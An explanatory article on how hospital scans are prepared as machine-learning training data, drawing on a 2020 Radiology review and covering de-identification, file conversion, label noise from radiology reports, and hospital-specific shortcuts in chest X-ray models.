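# Matthew Lungren on preparing medical imaging data for machine learning

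## The 2020 review and how hospital scans become training data

*Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning*, a review article by ten authors, appeared online in the journal *Radiology* in February 2020 and in print that April. It covers how medical scans are taken out of a hospital and turned into data a computer can learn from, which has to happen before anyone can build software that reads them.

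"Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning" lists the availability of suitable data among the main obstacles to developing AI for medical imaging and bringing it into clinics. In the review, suitable data are large, curated, labelled by experts, and representative of the patients, scanners and disease rates where the model will be used. According to the review, most research groups and companies have access only to small samples from small geographic areas. Preparing even those samples takes a lot of time and money, and the outcome is "algorithms with limited utility and poor generalization", meaning that they perform poorly on data from places or patients they were not trained on. The review aims to describe the basic steps of data preparation, explain the current limits of curation and explore new ways to address the shortage.

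Four of the review's ten authors, Martin Willemink, Wojciech Koszek, Cailin Hardell and Jie Wu, listed an affiliation with Segmed, a company in Menlo Park, California, that deals in medical imaging data. Willemink, the first author, also had a post in Stanford University's radiology department. The other six worked at Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and University College London. The NIH and funders outside the US government provided research support. A company that deals in imaging data stands to gain if developers believe that good data are scarce, so the Segmed link matters when weighing the review's argument. But complaints about scarce data are older than the review. In *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, Kohli, Summers and Geis (2017) reported on a 2016 conference session whose common theme was that everyone applying machine learning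 to medical images was "data starved". Ronald Summers of the NIH co-wrote both papers.

Matthew Lungren, the last author, is a radiologist who joined Stanford in 2014, where he led a pediatric interventional radiology service and set up a clinical AI research program. According to his Stanford profile, *Matthew Lungren*, that program "helped catalyze" what became the Stanford Center for AI in Medicine & Imaging. After a sabbatical in 2021, he moved to Microsoft, where his roles included chief scientific officer for health and life sciences. The profile now describes his Microsoft work in the past tense. He remains an adjunct professor of biomedical data science at Stanford and has a part-time clinical appointment at the University of California, San Francisco.

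### Supervised learning and the three sets

The methods that the authors had in view were mainly those of supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on images paired with labels. A label is the answer attached to an image, such as "nodule present". The model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given an image x, it produces a prediction f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. A loss function L measures how far that prediction falls from the label y. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the n training images small:

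(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The model learns only from the images and labels in this sum, and no term corrects for a scan with missing slices or a label that belongs to another patient. These errors carry the same weight in the average as sound examples, and training adjusts the parameters to fit them.

A low average loss on the training images does not show that the model will work on new ones, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Methods on Osteoporosis Classification with Radiographs*, a systematic review, outlines the usual procedure: collect and pre-process a dataset, train a model on one portion of it, then test the model. In practice there are usually three portions. The training set fixes the parameters. The validation set guides the developer's own choices, such as which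 of several designs to keep and when to stop training. The test set stays untouched until the end and supplies the score that the developer reports. (Doctors often use "validation" for what engineers call testing, and papers in this field mix the two usages.)

The data has to be split into training and test sets by patient, not by scan. If three of a woman's four scans are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, the model can do well on the fourth by recognising her ribs.

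### From the archive to the training set

Curation means selecting, cleaning, de-identifying and organising scans, which includes removing duplicates, so that a team can use them to train or test a model. Annotation means labelling an image or marking regions on it, such as by outlining a tumour.

Suppose a team wants a model to find lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. One scan it could use is a chest CT (computed tomography) that a hospital made in 2018 for a patient with a cough. The CT is a stack of cross-sectional x-ray images called slices.

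The team needs permission before it builds software with hospital scans, because this is a secondary use of images that patients had taken for their own care. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that examines research on people, decides whether the study may go ahead. For old scans, it often waives individual consent. People disagree about who should have a say over such data. A 2020 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) sets out a framework by David Larson and colleagues at Stanford, who hold that nobody truly owns clinical data once care is over. In their view, patients, hospitals and developers all have a duty to see that the data benefit future patients. Under the framework, hospitals may release de-identified data for research if the recipients identify themselves and behave ethically. The terms of approval also shape the dataset.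 If a board allows only two years of scans from one hospital, or if the team must ask each patient and the sickest reply least often, the model trains only on the remaining patients' scans.

Next the team has to find the scans. Hospitals keep images in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, which lets a doctor call up a known patient's scan within seconds. Researchers need to find whole groups of scans, such as every chest CT over several years in adults without earlier lung surgery. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, most medical images sit in isolated PACS archives that serve local clinical needs well, and hospitals rarely share them because they lack motivation and resources and worry about privacy. The search is awkward even inside one hospital, because technologists name the same examination in different ways, and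 a single chest CT can contain thin slices, thick slices, a positioning image and a page listing the radiation dose. A search by examination name will miss some scans and include some that don't belong. Missing scans at random only makes the dataset smaller, but if the search misses every scan from one clinic or machine, the model never learns from them.

Retrieval can delay a whole project. In *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets*, Magudia, Bridge and colleagues (2021) use their own retrospective study to describe the roadblocks that investigators may meet at this step. They warn of significant delays, even though they had ethical approval and worked with their own institution's records. A developer outside the hospital would face more obstacles.

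### Removing the patient's identity

The scan comes out of the archive as a set of files in DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the worldwide standard for medical images. Each file has a header made up of numbered fields, followed by the pixels. According to the National Cancer Institute, both can contain identifying information. The header holds the patient's name, birth date and record number, along with technical details that researchers need. The pixels can also show the patient's name if a machine or software has written it onto the image.

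The Safe Harbor standard in US privacy law lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Deleting the entire header would satisfy much of this list but ruin the data. In a June 2026 draft process, the Early Detection Research Network (EDRN), a US government cancer research network, aims to meet Safe Harbor while requiring certain header fields (EDRN, 2026). These include the scanner's manufacturer and model name, which allow a team to check later whether a machine learning model works on one brand of scanner but fails on another. EDRN prescribes shifting dates by a random offset that preserves their relative timing.

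Relative timing matters because growth is one of the main signs that a nodule is cancer. Suppose our patient has two scans 90 days apart, and a nodule doubles in volume between them. If the software shifts both dates by the same amount, the scans stay 90 days apart. If it picks a new random offset for each scan, it might move the first date back 40 days and the second forward 50. The scans would then appear to be 180 days apart, and the nodule would seem to have grown half as fast as it did, with nothing in the images to reveal the error.

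Identifying information in the pixels is harder to deal with. The ACR Bulletin, from the American College of Radiology, calls de-identification in imaging "notoriously difficult" and reports that few available tools succeed completely, especially on large and varied collections. Names "burned in" to an image can remain even after the header has been cleaned perfectly. They are most common in ultrasound and scanned documents, and in a chest CT they are most likely to be on an extra page, such as a saved screenshot. ACR's *Exporting Medical Images* advises staff who save a picture for other uses to capture only the anatomy or to turn off the patient-information overlay first. This works for a single lecture slide but doesn't help with 10,000 scans already in an archive.

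Anatomy can also identify people, since software can rebuild a face from a head scan. The University of Utah's image services therefore removes scalp and skull surfaces before giving images to researchers. It cannot yet remove burned-in text, so some ultrasound and positron emission tomography (PET) images may be unavailable. It also doesn't give researchers a table linking the anonymous scans back to patients. This protects privacy, but if our patient has a biopsy a year later, the research team cannot add the result to her scan. A team that wants to use outcomes as labels has to link them to the scans before de-identification.

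Automation has improved some of this. RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, updated in May 2026, describes AI techniques that detect and remove facial structures from brain scans. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) presents synthetic DICOM data and tools for testing de-identification software. Because testers can know exactly which identifiers the synthetic data contains, they can count how many the software removes. A good score on these files doesn't show how well the software will handle a particular hospital's unusual practices. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tells its researchers that de-identification may not remove every identifying feature. It holds the lead investigator responsible whichever tool the team uses, and strongly recommends a manual audit afterwards.

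### Moving, checking and converting the scan

The de-identified scans then have to be transferred to the computers used for training. One CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, is about half a megabyte. A chest CT of 300 slices is about 157 megabytes, and a single copy of 10,000 such scans is about 1.6 terabytes. Transfers this large can lose individual slices. If the slices are a millimetre apart and ten consecutive ones go missing, a nodule six millimetres across could lie wholly within the gap, while the scan would still be labelled "nodule present". The model would then be penalised during training for correctly classifying the remaining lung as normal.

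During quality control, a person or a program checks for such faults by confirming that the scan shows the right body part, that the slices are complete and in order, and that the patient did not move enough to blur the image. But a team that discards every blurred scan trains its model on cleaner images than the model will receive in a clinic.

The team also has to check for duplicate scans. The National Academies slides warn of "Frankenstein data sets", assembled from several unknown sources, with wrong labels and duplicate scans. Duplicates do most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. If a model is right on 80% of new scans and on every scan it has memorised, and a tenth of the test set consists of copies from the training set, its score will be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100, or 82%. The developer will report that higher number, although the model is still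 right on only 80% of new scans.

Checking also accounts for much of the cost. The University of Utah's service charges researchers about $180 an hour. At that rate, checking 10,000 scans for two minutes each would take 333 hours and cost $60,000, before any labeling.

The last step is to convert the files from DICOM, which many training programs do not read, into a simpler format such as NIfTI, which is common in research, or PNG, an ordinary picture format. Collective Minds, a company that sells imaging software, warns in its guide *Medical Imaging Data* that conversion often drops header information without notice. It adds that choosing the wrong intensity scale or bit depth can subtly change the image without producing an obvious error.

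CT shows how this happens. The scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs x-rays, in Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. Many scanners store these values shifted upward so that none is negative, and the header holds the numbers needed to undo the shift:

Hounsfield value = slope × stored value + intercept

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, both common, the stored value for water is 1,024. A program that loses the header and uses this number without converting it will treat water as dense bone. If every scan has the same fault, the model may adjust to it during training and then fail on correctly converted scans. If only one hospital's scans have it, the model can learn to tell the hospitals apart.

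Reducing bit depth also loses detail, though less noticeably. CT values span about 4,096 steps, and a standard 8-bit picture has 256 shades of grey, so covering the full range means each shade represents 16 Hounsfield units. Developers usually assign the shades to a narrower range instead. A typical setting for lungs runs from −1,350 to 150 and shows a nodule's edges well, but everything above 150 turns the same white, including the calcium that often marks a nodule as harmless. Keeping the unaltered DICOM original with the converted copy is good practice, as Collective Minds advises.

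### How ready a dataset is

A developer who is offered "a million scans" by a hospital knows little about how usable they are, since the scans may have been through all of these steps or none. Hugh Harvey, the University College London member of the review's team, had written about this problem in 2017. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Is medical imaging data ready for artificial intelligence?*, he complained that data readiness was still largely impossible to quantify, and he adapted a scale from D up to A by Neil Lawrence, then a professor of computational biology at the University of Sheffield. Harvey likens level D to owning a massive oil field that is totally inaccessible to the people who want to extract the oil. A PACS archive is at level D for any outside developer, however many scans it contains, and approval and retrieval are the first steps out of that level.

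Harvey took the idea further with the computer scientist Ben Glocker in *A Standardised Approach for Preparing Imaging Data for Machine Learning Tasks* (2019), a book chapter. They write that after two decades of digital imaging, scans are extremely abundant, but clean and well-curated data remain relatively scarce. The shortage described in the 2020 review is mostly a shortage of prepared data, which a hospital does not relieve by making more scans.

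Willemink returned to the subject six years later as a co-author of *Real-World Imaging Data*, a viewpoint by Wu, de Araujo and colleagues that *JMIR Medical Informatics* published in July 2026. *Real-World Imaging Data* credits better imaging infrastructure, standardization and de-identification technology with making routine hospital scans usable as research data. Yet the difficulties it lists are close to the steps above: complex de-identification, harmonization (making scans from different sources comparable), file storage, file transfer and computing power. It notes that insurance claims and written records are lighter and easier to de-identify. The biggest change is the audience, which is now drug companies and life-science researchers, who could use old scans to design trials or to watch for a drug's effects after its approval. The viewpoint attributes their limited use of imaging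 mainly to lack of awareness. Willemink and Wu, who both worked on the 2020 review, wrote from Segmed, a supplier of imaging data, so this explanation comes from people with a commercial reason to raise awareness. The technical difficulties are better evidence, since a supplier has little to gain by exaggerating how hard its data are to use.

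## Labels, annotation and ground truth

After a team has cleaned and converted its scans, it needs a label for each one. *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* treats expert labelling as a requirement. Expert labelling depends on a reference standard, which is the method the team uses to decide on the right answer, such as a biopsy or a vote among radiologists. The labels that the team then treats as correct are called the ground truth.

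Ground truth labels can be wrong. If three radiologists all overlook a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on an X-ray, their vote makes "no pneumothorax" the ground truth for that image. A model that correctly detects the pneumothorax is then scored as having made an error.

### Types of label

*Image annotation and curation in radiology* (Galbusera and Cina, 2024) lists the usual types of annotation. An annotator can assign a category to an image or a whole examination, mark the position and size of a region, outline a structure exactly, or record the coordinates of landmarks. For a chest CT with a lung nodule, the label could be "nodule present" for the whole scan, a box around the nodule, or its outline on every slice where it appears.

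Outlining a tumour takes far more work than labelling a whole scan. A tumour 30 millimetres across appears on about 30 slices if the slices are a millimetre apart, so an annotator has to draw 30 outlines by hand. A whole-scan label takes one click, but it doesn't identify which of 300 slices show the tumour, and Galbusera and Cina note that models trained on such labels need a huge number of examples. Outlines can also be wrong, because annotators disagree about where a hazy edge ends. Drawing the edge of a 10-millimetre nodule one millimetre too far out all round increases its diameter to 12 millimetres and its volume by 73%.

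### Sources of labels

For cancer, the most direct source of ground truth is pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. A biopsy is expensive and carries some risk, so doctors order one only when they are worried. A dataset of biopsied nodules therefore leaves out most of the harmless-looking ones. The needle also sometimes misses the tumour.

Follow-up bases the label on what happened to the patient later. A solid nodule that hasn't grown in two years was very probably harmless. The main drawback is the wait. Patients also move away or die of something else, and those who remain may differ from those who left.

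In expert reading, radiologists look at the images again to label them for a dataset. This works for any scan, but radiologists can't label a disease that the image doesn't show. *High performance with fewer labels using semi-weakly supervised learning* points out that expert radiologists are in high demand, and that hiring several per scan to guard against mistakes still leaves disagreements between them.

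The cheapest source of labels is the radiologist's original report on the scan. Hospitals have one for nearly every examination, and software can turn the text into labels for hundreds of thousands of scans. But the radiologist wrote the report to answer another doctor's particular question, so it may leave out things that are plainly visible.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest films show a disease, and a team takes its labels from the reports. The labels mark 80% of the diseased films as positive (80% sensitivity) and 95% of the healthy films as negative (95% specificity).

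| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Label negative | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Now the team tests a flawless model against these labels. It flags all 100 diseased films and no others, but these include only 80 of the 125 films labelled positive, so the team records a sensitivity of 64%. A model that repeats every error in the labels scores 100%, although it misses 20 sick patients and raises 45 false alarms.

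If p is the share of films that show the disease, s the sensitivity of the labels and c their specificity, the flawless model's measured sensitivity is

p·s / ( p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c) )

This problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 films showed the disease, the same labelling method would mark 8 of them and about 50 healthy films as diseased, and the flawless model would score about 14%.

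Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem with 10,000 artificial cases in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, a flawless model's measured sensitivity fell to about 53%, as the formula predicts. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, which would produce 69%, but the results section gives 90%.) The simulation drew the model's errors and the labels' errors independently, so it doesn't cover a model that shares the labels' mistakes and therefore looks better than it is.

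A model picks up such mistakes in training if they can be predicted from the images. Suppose the errors in the example fall at random. If a film has probability P of showing the disease, it has probability 0.8P + 0.05(1 − P), or 0.05 + 0.75P, of carrying a positive label. A model that learns the label probability perfectly will give the wrong probabilities of disease but still rank the films correctly. Suppose instead that reports tend to omit an enlarged heart when the patient is in intensive care. Intensive-care films often show tubes and wires, so the model can learn to call the heart normal whenever these appear.

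### CheXpert and uncertain findings

A common compromise is to train on labels taken from radiology reports and have radiologists label a smaller test set. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) did this with 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 Stanford patients. Lungren was joint last author with the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

Their rule-based labelling software searched the "Impression" of each report, which summarizes the main findings, for phrases that radiologists on the team had listed for 14 observations. It classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The software first checked for expressions of doubt such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", because a rule that treats "exclude pneumothorax" as a denial would misread that phrase. It then combined the mentions into one label per observation, and left the label blank if the report didn't mention the observation.

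Uncertain labels were common. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the training studies had an uncertain label and 6.8% had a positive one. The team tried five ways of handling uncertain labels: skipping them, counting them all as absent, counting them all as present, replacing them with a first model's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third answer. They compared the resulting models on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the films. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random film showing the disease above a random film without it.

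No single method of handling uncertain labels scored best for every finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain labels as present gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting them as absent. The team suspected that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean it is present. For an enlarged heart, treating "uncertain" as a third answer gave the highest AUC, 0.854. Skipping the uncertain cases gave the lowest, 0.828, perhaps because many of them were borderline cases that a model needs in its training data. For consolidation, counting uncertain labels as present gave the lowest score, although that difference could be chance. Reports often contained the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the radiologists who checked the films often settled on atelectasis.

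The final test used the majority vote of five radiologists on 500 studies as ground truth and compared the model with three other radiologists. The model did better than all three on enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around them (pleural effusion), but worse than all three on atelectasis. Neither the model nor the three radiologists had the patient's history or earlier films, which radiologists normally use.

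### When the report and the film disagree

On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the CheXpert software scored 0.969 out of 1 for detecting mentions of findings. The measure, F1, penalizes both misses and false alarms. The test compared the software's labels with the reports' wording, but didn't check whether that wording matched the films.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021), again with Lungren as joint last author, compared two sets of labels for the same 500 test studies. One radiologist had labelled the report summaries without seeing the films, and the five-radiologist vote supplied labels from the films alone. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over eight conditions, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels.

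Reports often left out an enlarged heart. Of the 151 studies in which the film readers saw one, 101 had a negative report label. In intensive care, where patients have repeated films, radiologists often mention the heart only if it has changed. The opposite happened with pleural effusion, where 65 studies were positive by report but negative by film. Many of those reports used words like "decreased" or "trace residual", because the writer had seen earlier films with more fluid. The choice to treat the film readers' vote as ground truth means such cases count as errors in the report, though the writer may well have been right.

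Part of the gap came from the labelling rules. The radiologist who labelled reports had instructions to mark only the most specific condition, so a report with "enlarged heart" got no mark for the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum". The film readers marked both. That category accounted for 223 of the disagreements.

The team then trained a language model to predict, from the report, what a reader would see on the film. Paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of films was too expensive, so the training labels came from an image model. The resulting labels agreed better with the film readers than the rule-based labels did, raising the average F1 from 0.54 to 0.68. They also agreed better with the film readers than did the radiologist who had read the reports. The findings in a report can help predict others it doesn't mention. For example, a mention of pleural effusion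 more than quadrupled the odds that film readers would see a lung opacity. But a label inferred this way reflects what is usual for similar patients and can be wrong for an individual. Without the broad category that had the 223 disagreements, the average gain over the rule-based labels falls from 0.14 to about 0.08.

Olatunji and colleagues (2019), at the imaging AI company Enlitic, also reported a "surprisingly large discrepancy" between what radiologists saw and what they reported in 1,000 deliberately difficult chest studies. Results for brain scans were more mixed. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) studied magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans at King's College Hospital in London. Their neuroradiologists labelled reports, then checked the labels against the images from 500 examinations. For the simple question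 of whether a scan was normal, the report labels had 98.7% sensitivity and 96.6% specificity.

Sensitivity varied among the finer labels. It was 97.9% for masses such as tumours and 94.4% for acute stroke, but 69.2% for haemorrhage and 60.0% for abnormalities outside the skull. The test set for these categories had only 250 examinations, so the figures for rarer ones probably come from only a few patients. Most misses occurred because the radiologist's report did not mention the abnormality. A radiologist checking whether a tumour had returned might leave out the old effects of radiotherapy, and might mention slight shrinkage of the brain to a neurologist asking about dementia but not to a surgeon asking about an aneurysm.

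Replacing neuroradiologists with cheaper annotators made labels less accurate, even when the task was reading text. A neurologist with ten years' experience and six months of training in the task caught only 77.2% of the abnormal reports. Wood and colleagues trained software on that neurologist's labels to identify abnormal reports. When set to catch 90% of them, the software had a specificity of 89.5%, compared with 97.7% when trained on a neuroradiologist's labels.

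### Panels of radiologists

If reports are unreliable, a team can ask several radiologists to read the images again. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested how repeatable such panels' answers are in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Google funded the study and employed most of the team. Six radiologists from a pool of nine read each of 1,100 chest films from five Indian hospitals, first alone and then as two separate panels of three. Each panel discussed its disagreements anonymously in written comments online, so that senior radiologists could not dominate.

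The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, between two single readers and between the two panels under three ways of reaching a decision. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
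| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best method depends on why readers disagree. Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone points them out, so a majority vote discards the correct answer when only one reader spots the fracture. Discussion helped with edema, where readers see the same haze but differ over how much of it counts as edema. No method worked well for nodules, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that another type of scan, such as a CT, may be needed.

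They measured agreement between panels, with no CT or later diagnosis to show which panel was right. Readers can agree often even when one of them misses many findings. When Wood and colleagues had their neurologist and a trainee radiologist label the same reports, the two agreed at a level researchers commonly call substantial (a kappa of 0.64), yet the trainee caught only 64.4% of the findings that the specialists marked.

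### Recording labels during routine work

A radiologist reading a patient's scan already does most of an annotator's job. In interactive reporting, the radiologist measures or marks a finding on the image, and the report's text links to that mark. Each link connects a phrase such as "8 mm nodule" to a place in the scan, giving a developer both a label and its location. Les Folio, a co-author of the 2020 review, worked on such reports at the NIH Clinical Center. In AuntMinnie's *NIH finds favor with multimedia radiology reports*, Folio predicted that the links "will enhance machine learning". Radiologists used the links more at the NIH than at the University of Virginia, probably because the NIH runs many clinical trials, which require measurements.

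Synoptic reporting replaces free text with fixed fields, such as "pleural effusion: none, small, moderate, large". Software can read the answers without interpreting prose, and if a field is required, the radiologist can't leave that finding out. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* (Pinto dos Santos and Baeßler, 2018) connected this kind of reporting to the large amounts of standardized data needed to train AI.

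Both approaches require busy radiologists to change how they work, and uptake has been slow. According to the European Society of Radiology's *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (2023), a shared technical standard for report templates was "not widely adopted", and a newer standard for interactive multimedia reports looked more promising. In a survey presented in 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), most radiologists felt positive about interactive reports and associated them with fewer errors. The survey recorded opinions and didn't test label accuracy. A linked mark still shows only what the radiologist noticed and thought worth marking, and a rushed radiologist can click "none" in a required field without looking.

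### Report labelling by language models

Large language models have made it much easier to get labels from ordinary prose. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that, until recently, developers had to train a separate language model for each labelling task. Now they can write instructions for a general one. *CLEAR* (2025) compared a language-model labeller with the CheXpert rules and with CheXbert, an older neural labeller. The language-model labeller's accuracy on positive findings, averaged over 13 conditions, was 15.8% higher than that of the better of the two older methods.

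By 2026 researchers were also using the new models to repair old datasets. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to relabel the reports of CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CTs, for 18 abnormalities. For hospitals that can't send reports to an outside company, *ChestPheNoT* (2026) presents models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are small enough to run locally. They return each label with the words in the report that support it, so a reviewer can check a doubtful label in seconds.

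Uncertain findings in radiology reports remain difficult to label. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o identified only some of the uncertain findings that people had marked in reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. The CT-RATE project instructed its model to label uncertain findings as present. CheXpert's results suggest that this approach works better for some conditions than others, however accurately the model reads the reports.

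Small labeling errors still matter for rare diseases. If 1 film in 100 shows a disease, a flawless model tested against labels with perfect sensitivity and 98% specificity would have a measured sensitivity of only about 34%.

Better reading also can't recover a finding that the report never mentions. In the 500 CheXpert test studies, a radiologist reading the summaries found at most 50 of the 151 enlarged hearts, and a language model that matched the radiologist would do no better. Giving the model the full report would help, since some findings appear only in the body of the text, and earlier reports could explain a phrase like "otherwise stable". Neither would help if the radiologist who wrote the report missed a finding. Jain and colleagues describe a report that omitted a pleural effusion visible on the film.

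The RSNA, the radiologists' society, exposed this gap while building a test set. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o extracted findings from reports and a smaller model sorted them into 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists then compared the labels with the films without seeing the reports, and three of them reviewed each film. For 619 of 1,000 films, the majority did not fully agree with the labels. That figure overstates the errors in ordinary reports because it includes answers of "agree mostly", the team had picked films with a range of difficulty, and some mistakes came from the smaller model's sorting. The team chose its final 200 films from the other 381, so the benchmark leaves out the films where the reports and the radiologists most clearly disagreed.

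## Representative data and performance in other hospitals

A model can learn from perfectly labelled scans and still fail at another hospital. To avoid this, developers need representative data, which match the patients, scanners and disease rates in the places where doctors will use the model. Developers measure how well a model generalizes with an external test, which uses scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. An internal test uses new scans from the same hospitals as the training set.

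### Size and representativeness

A dataset can be large without being representative. A model might find 90% of cancers on one brand of scanner and 70% on another. If nine in ten cancers in the test set were scanned on the first brand, the model finds 88% overall. At a hospital where eight in ten are scanned on the second brand, it finds only 74%. A test set ten times as large, with the same mix of scanners, would measure the 88% more precisely but would still overestimate the model's performance at that hospital.

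The National Academies slides list a Stanford collection of 285,182 examinations, all from one institution. The National Lung Screening Trial's collection has only 26,254, but they come from several institutions. Testing a model in a second place doesn't always mean testing it on different kinds of patients. HealthITAnalytics describes a breast cancer model whose developers used 144,231 mammograms from Kaiser Permanente Washington for training and internal testing. The model did about as well on Swedish patients, but both groups were mostly White women, so the Swedish test gave little information about other patients.

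The way a team selects scans can also make its data less representative. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 possible sources of bias. One example is leaving out portable chest X-rays, which removes many of the sickest patients.

The review *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* describes small samples that come from small geographic areas. More scans from the same hospital would enlarge the samples but not the areas. For *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (2020), Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curtis Langlotz of Stanford looked at studies from 2015 to 2019 that compared image-reading algorithms with doctors. They could locate the US patients in 56 studies, and 40 of these used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states supplied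 no patients. This supports the review's claim about small areas, but Kaushal and colleagues did not test whether the algorithms failed in the missing states. A single Los Angeles hospital may also treat a more varied population than hospitals across several rural states.

### Shortcuts

Training favours any pattern that lowers the average loss, even one unrelated to the disease. A pattern that predicts the label for the wrong reason is called a shortcut. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that these tubes frequently appear in films labelled as pneumothorax. A model may therefore learn to detect the tube.

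If 70 of 100 pneumothorax films in a test set show a chest tube, a model that detects only tubes has a sensitivity of 70%. It misses all 30 patients without a tube, whom doctors most need to know about. Testing at other hospitals may not expose the problem, because they use chest tubes too. The developer has to score the films without tubes separately, so someone must first record which films show tubes.

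### Pneumonia models at three hospitals

Other shortcuts depend on the hospital. Zech and colleagues studied these using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. The table shows each model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

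| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other's hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise.

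The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on test films from both together, far above its score at either one. This was because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Across the two collections, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the films with pneumonia and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. Using only the hospital to rank the films, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

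A model can easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where a film was taken, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal marker that technologists place at the edge of the image to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the models used such clues, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the split between the two hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is better evidence for a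 shortcut than the comparison between hospitals, because the team deliberately changed the disease rates and kept the number of patients the same.

Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may reflect different definitions of pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which the other hospitals' labels did less often. The model trained on data from both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, although the uncertainty there was large, so the results don't show that combining hospitals' data is a mistake. Drawing on the wider literature, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) caution in *In the Picture* that merging datasets can introduce shortcuts and that a larger dataset doesn't guarantee a better model.

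Disease rates also affect what a positive result means. The team set the combined model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 49% of the films it flagged had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.5% at the NIH.

One way to avoid the problem is to train a model for a single hospital and use it nowhere else. Drukker and colleagues similarly suggest either collecting enough cases from every type of scanner or training a model for one type and using it only on that type. But shortcuts exist within a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

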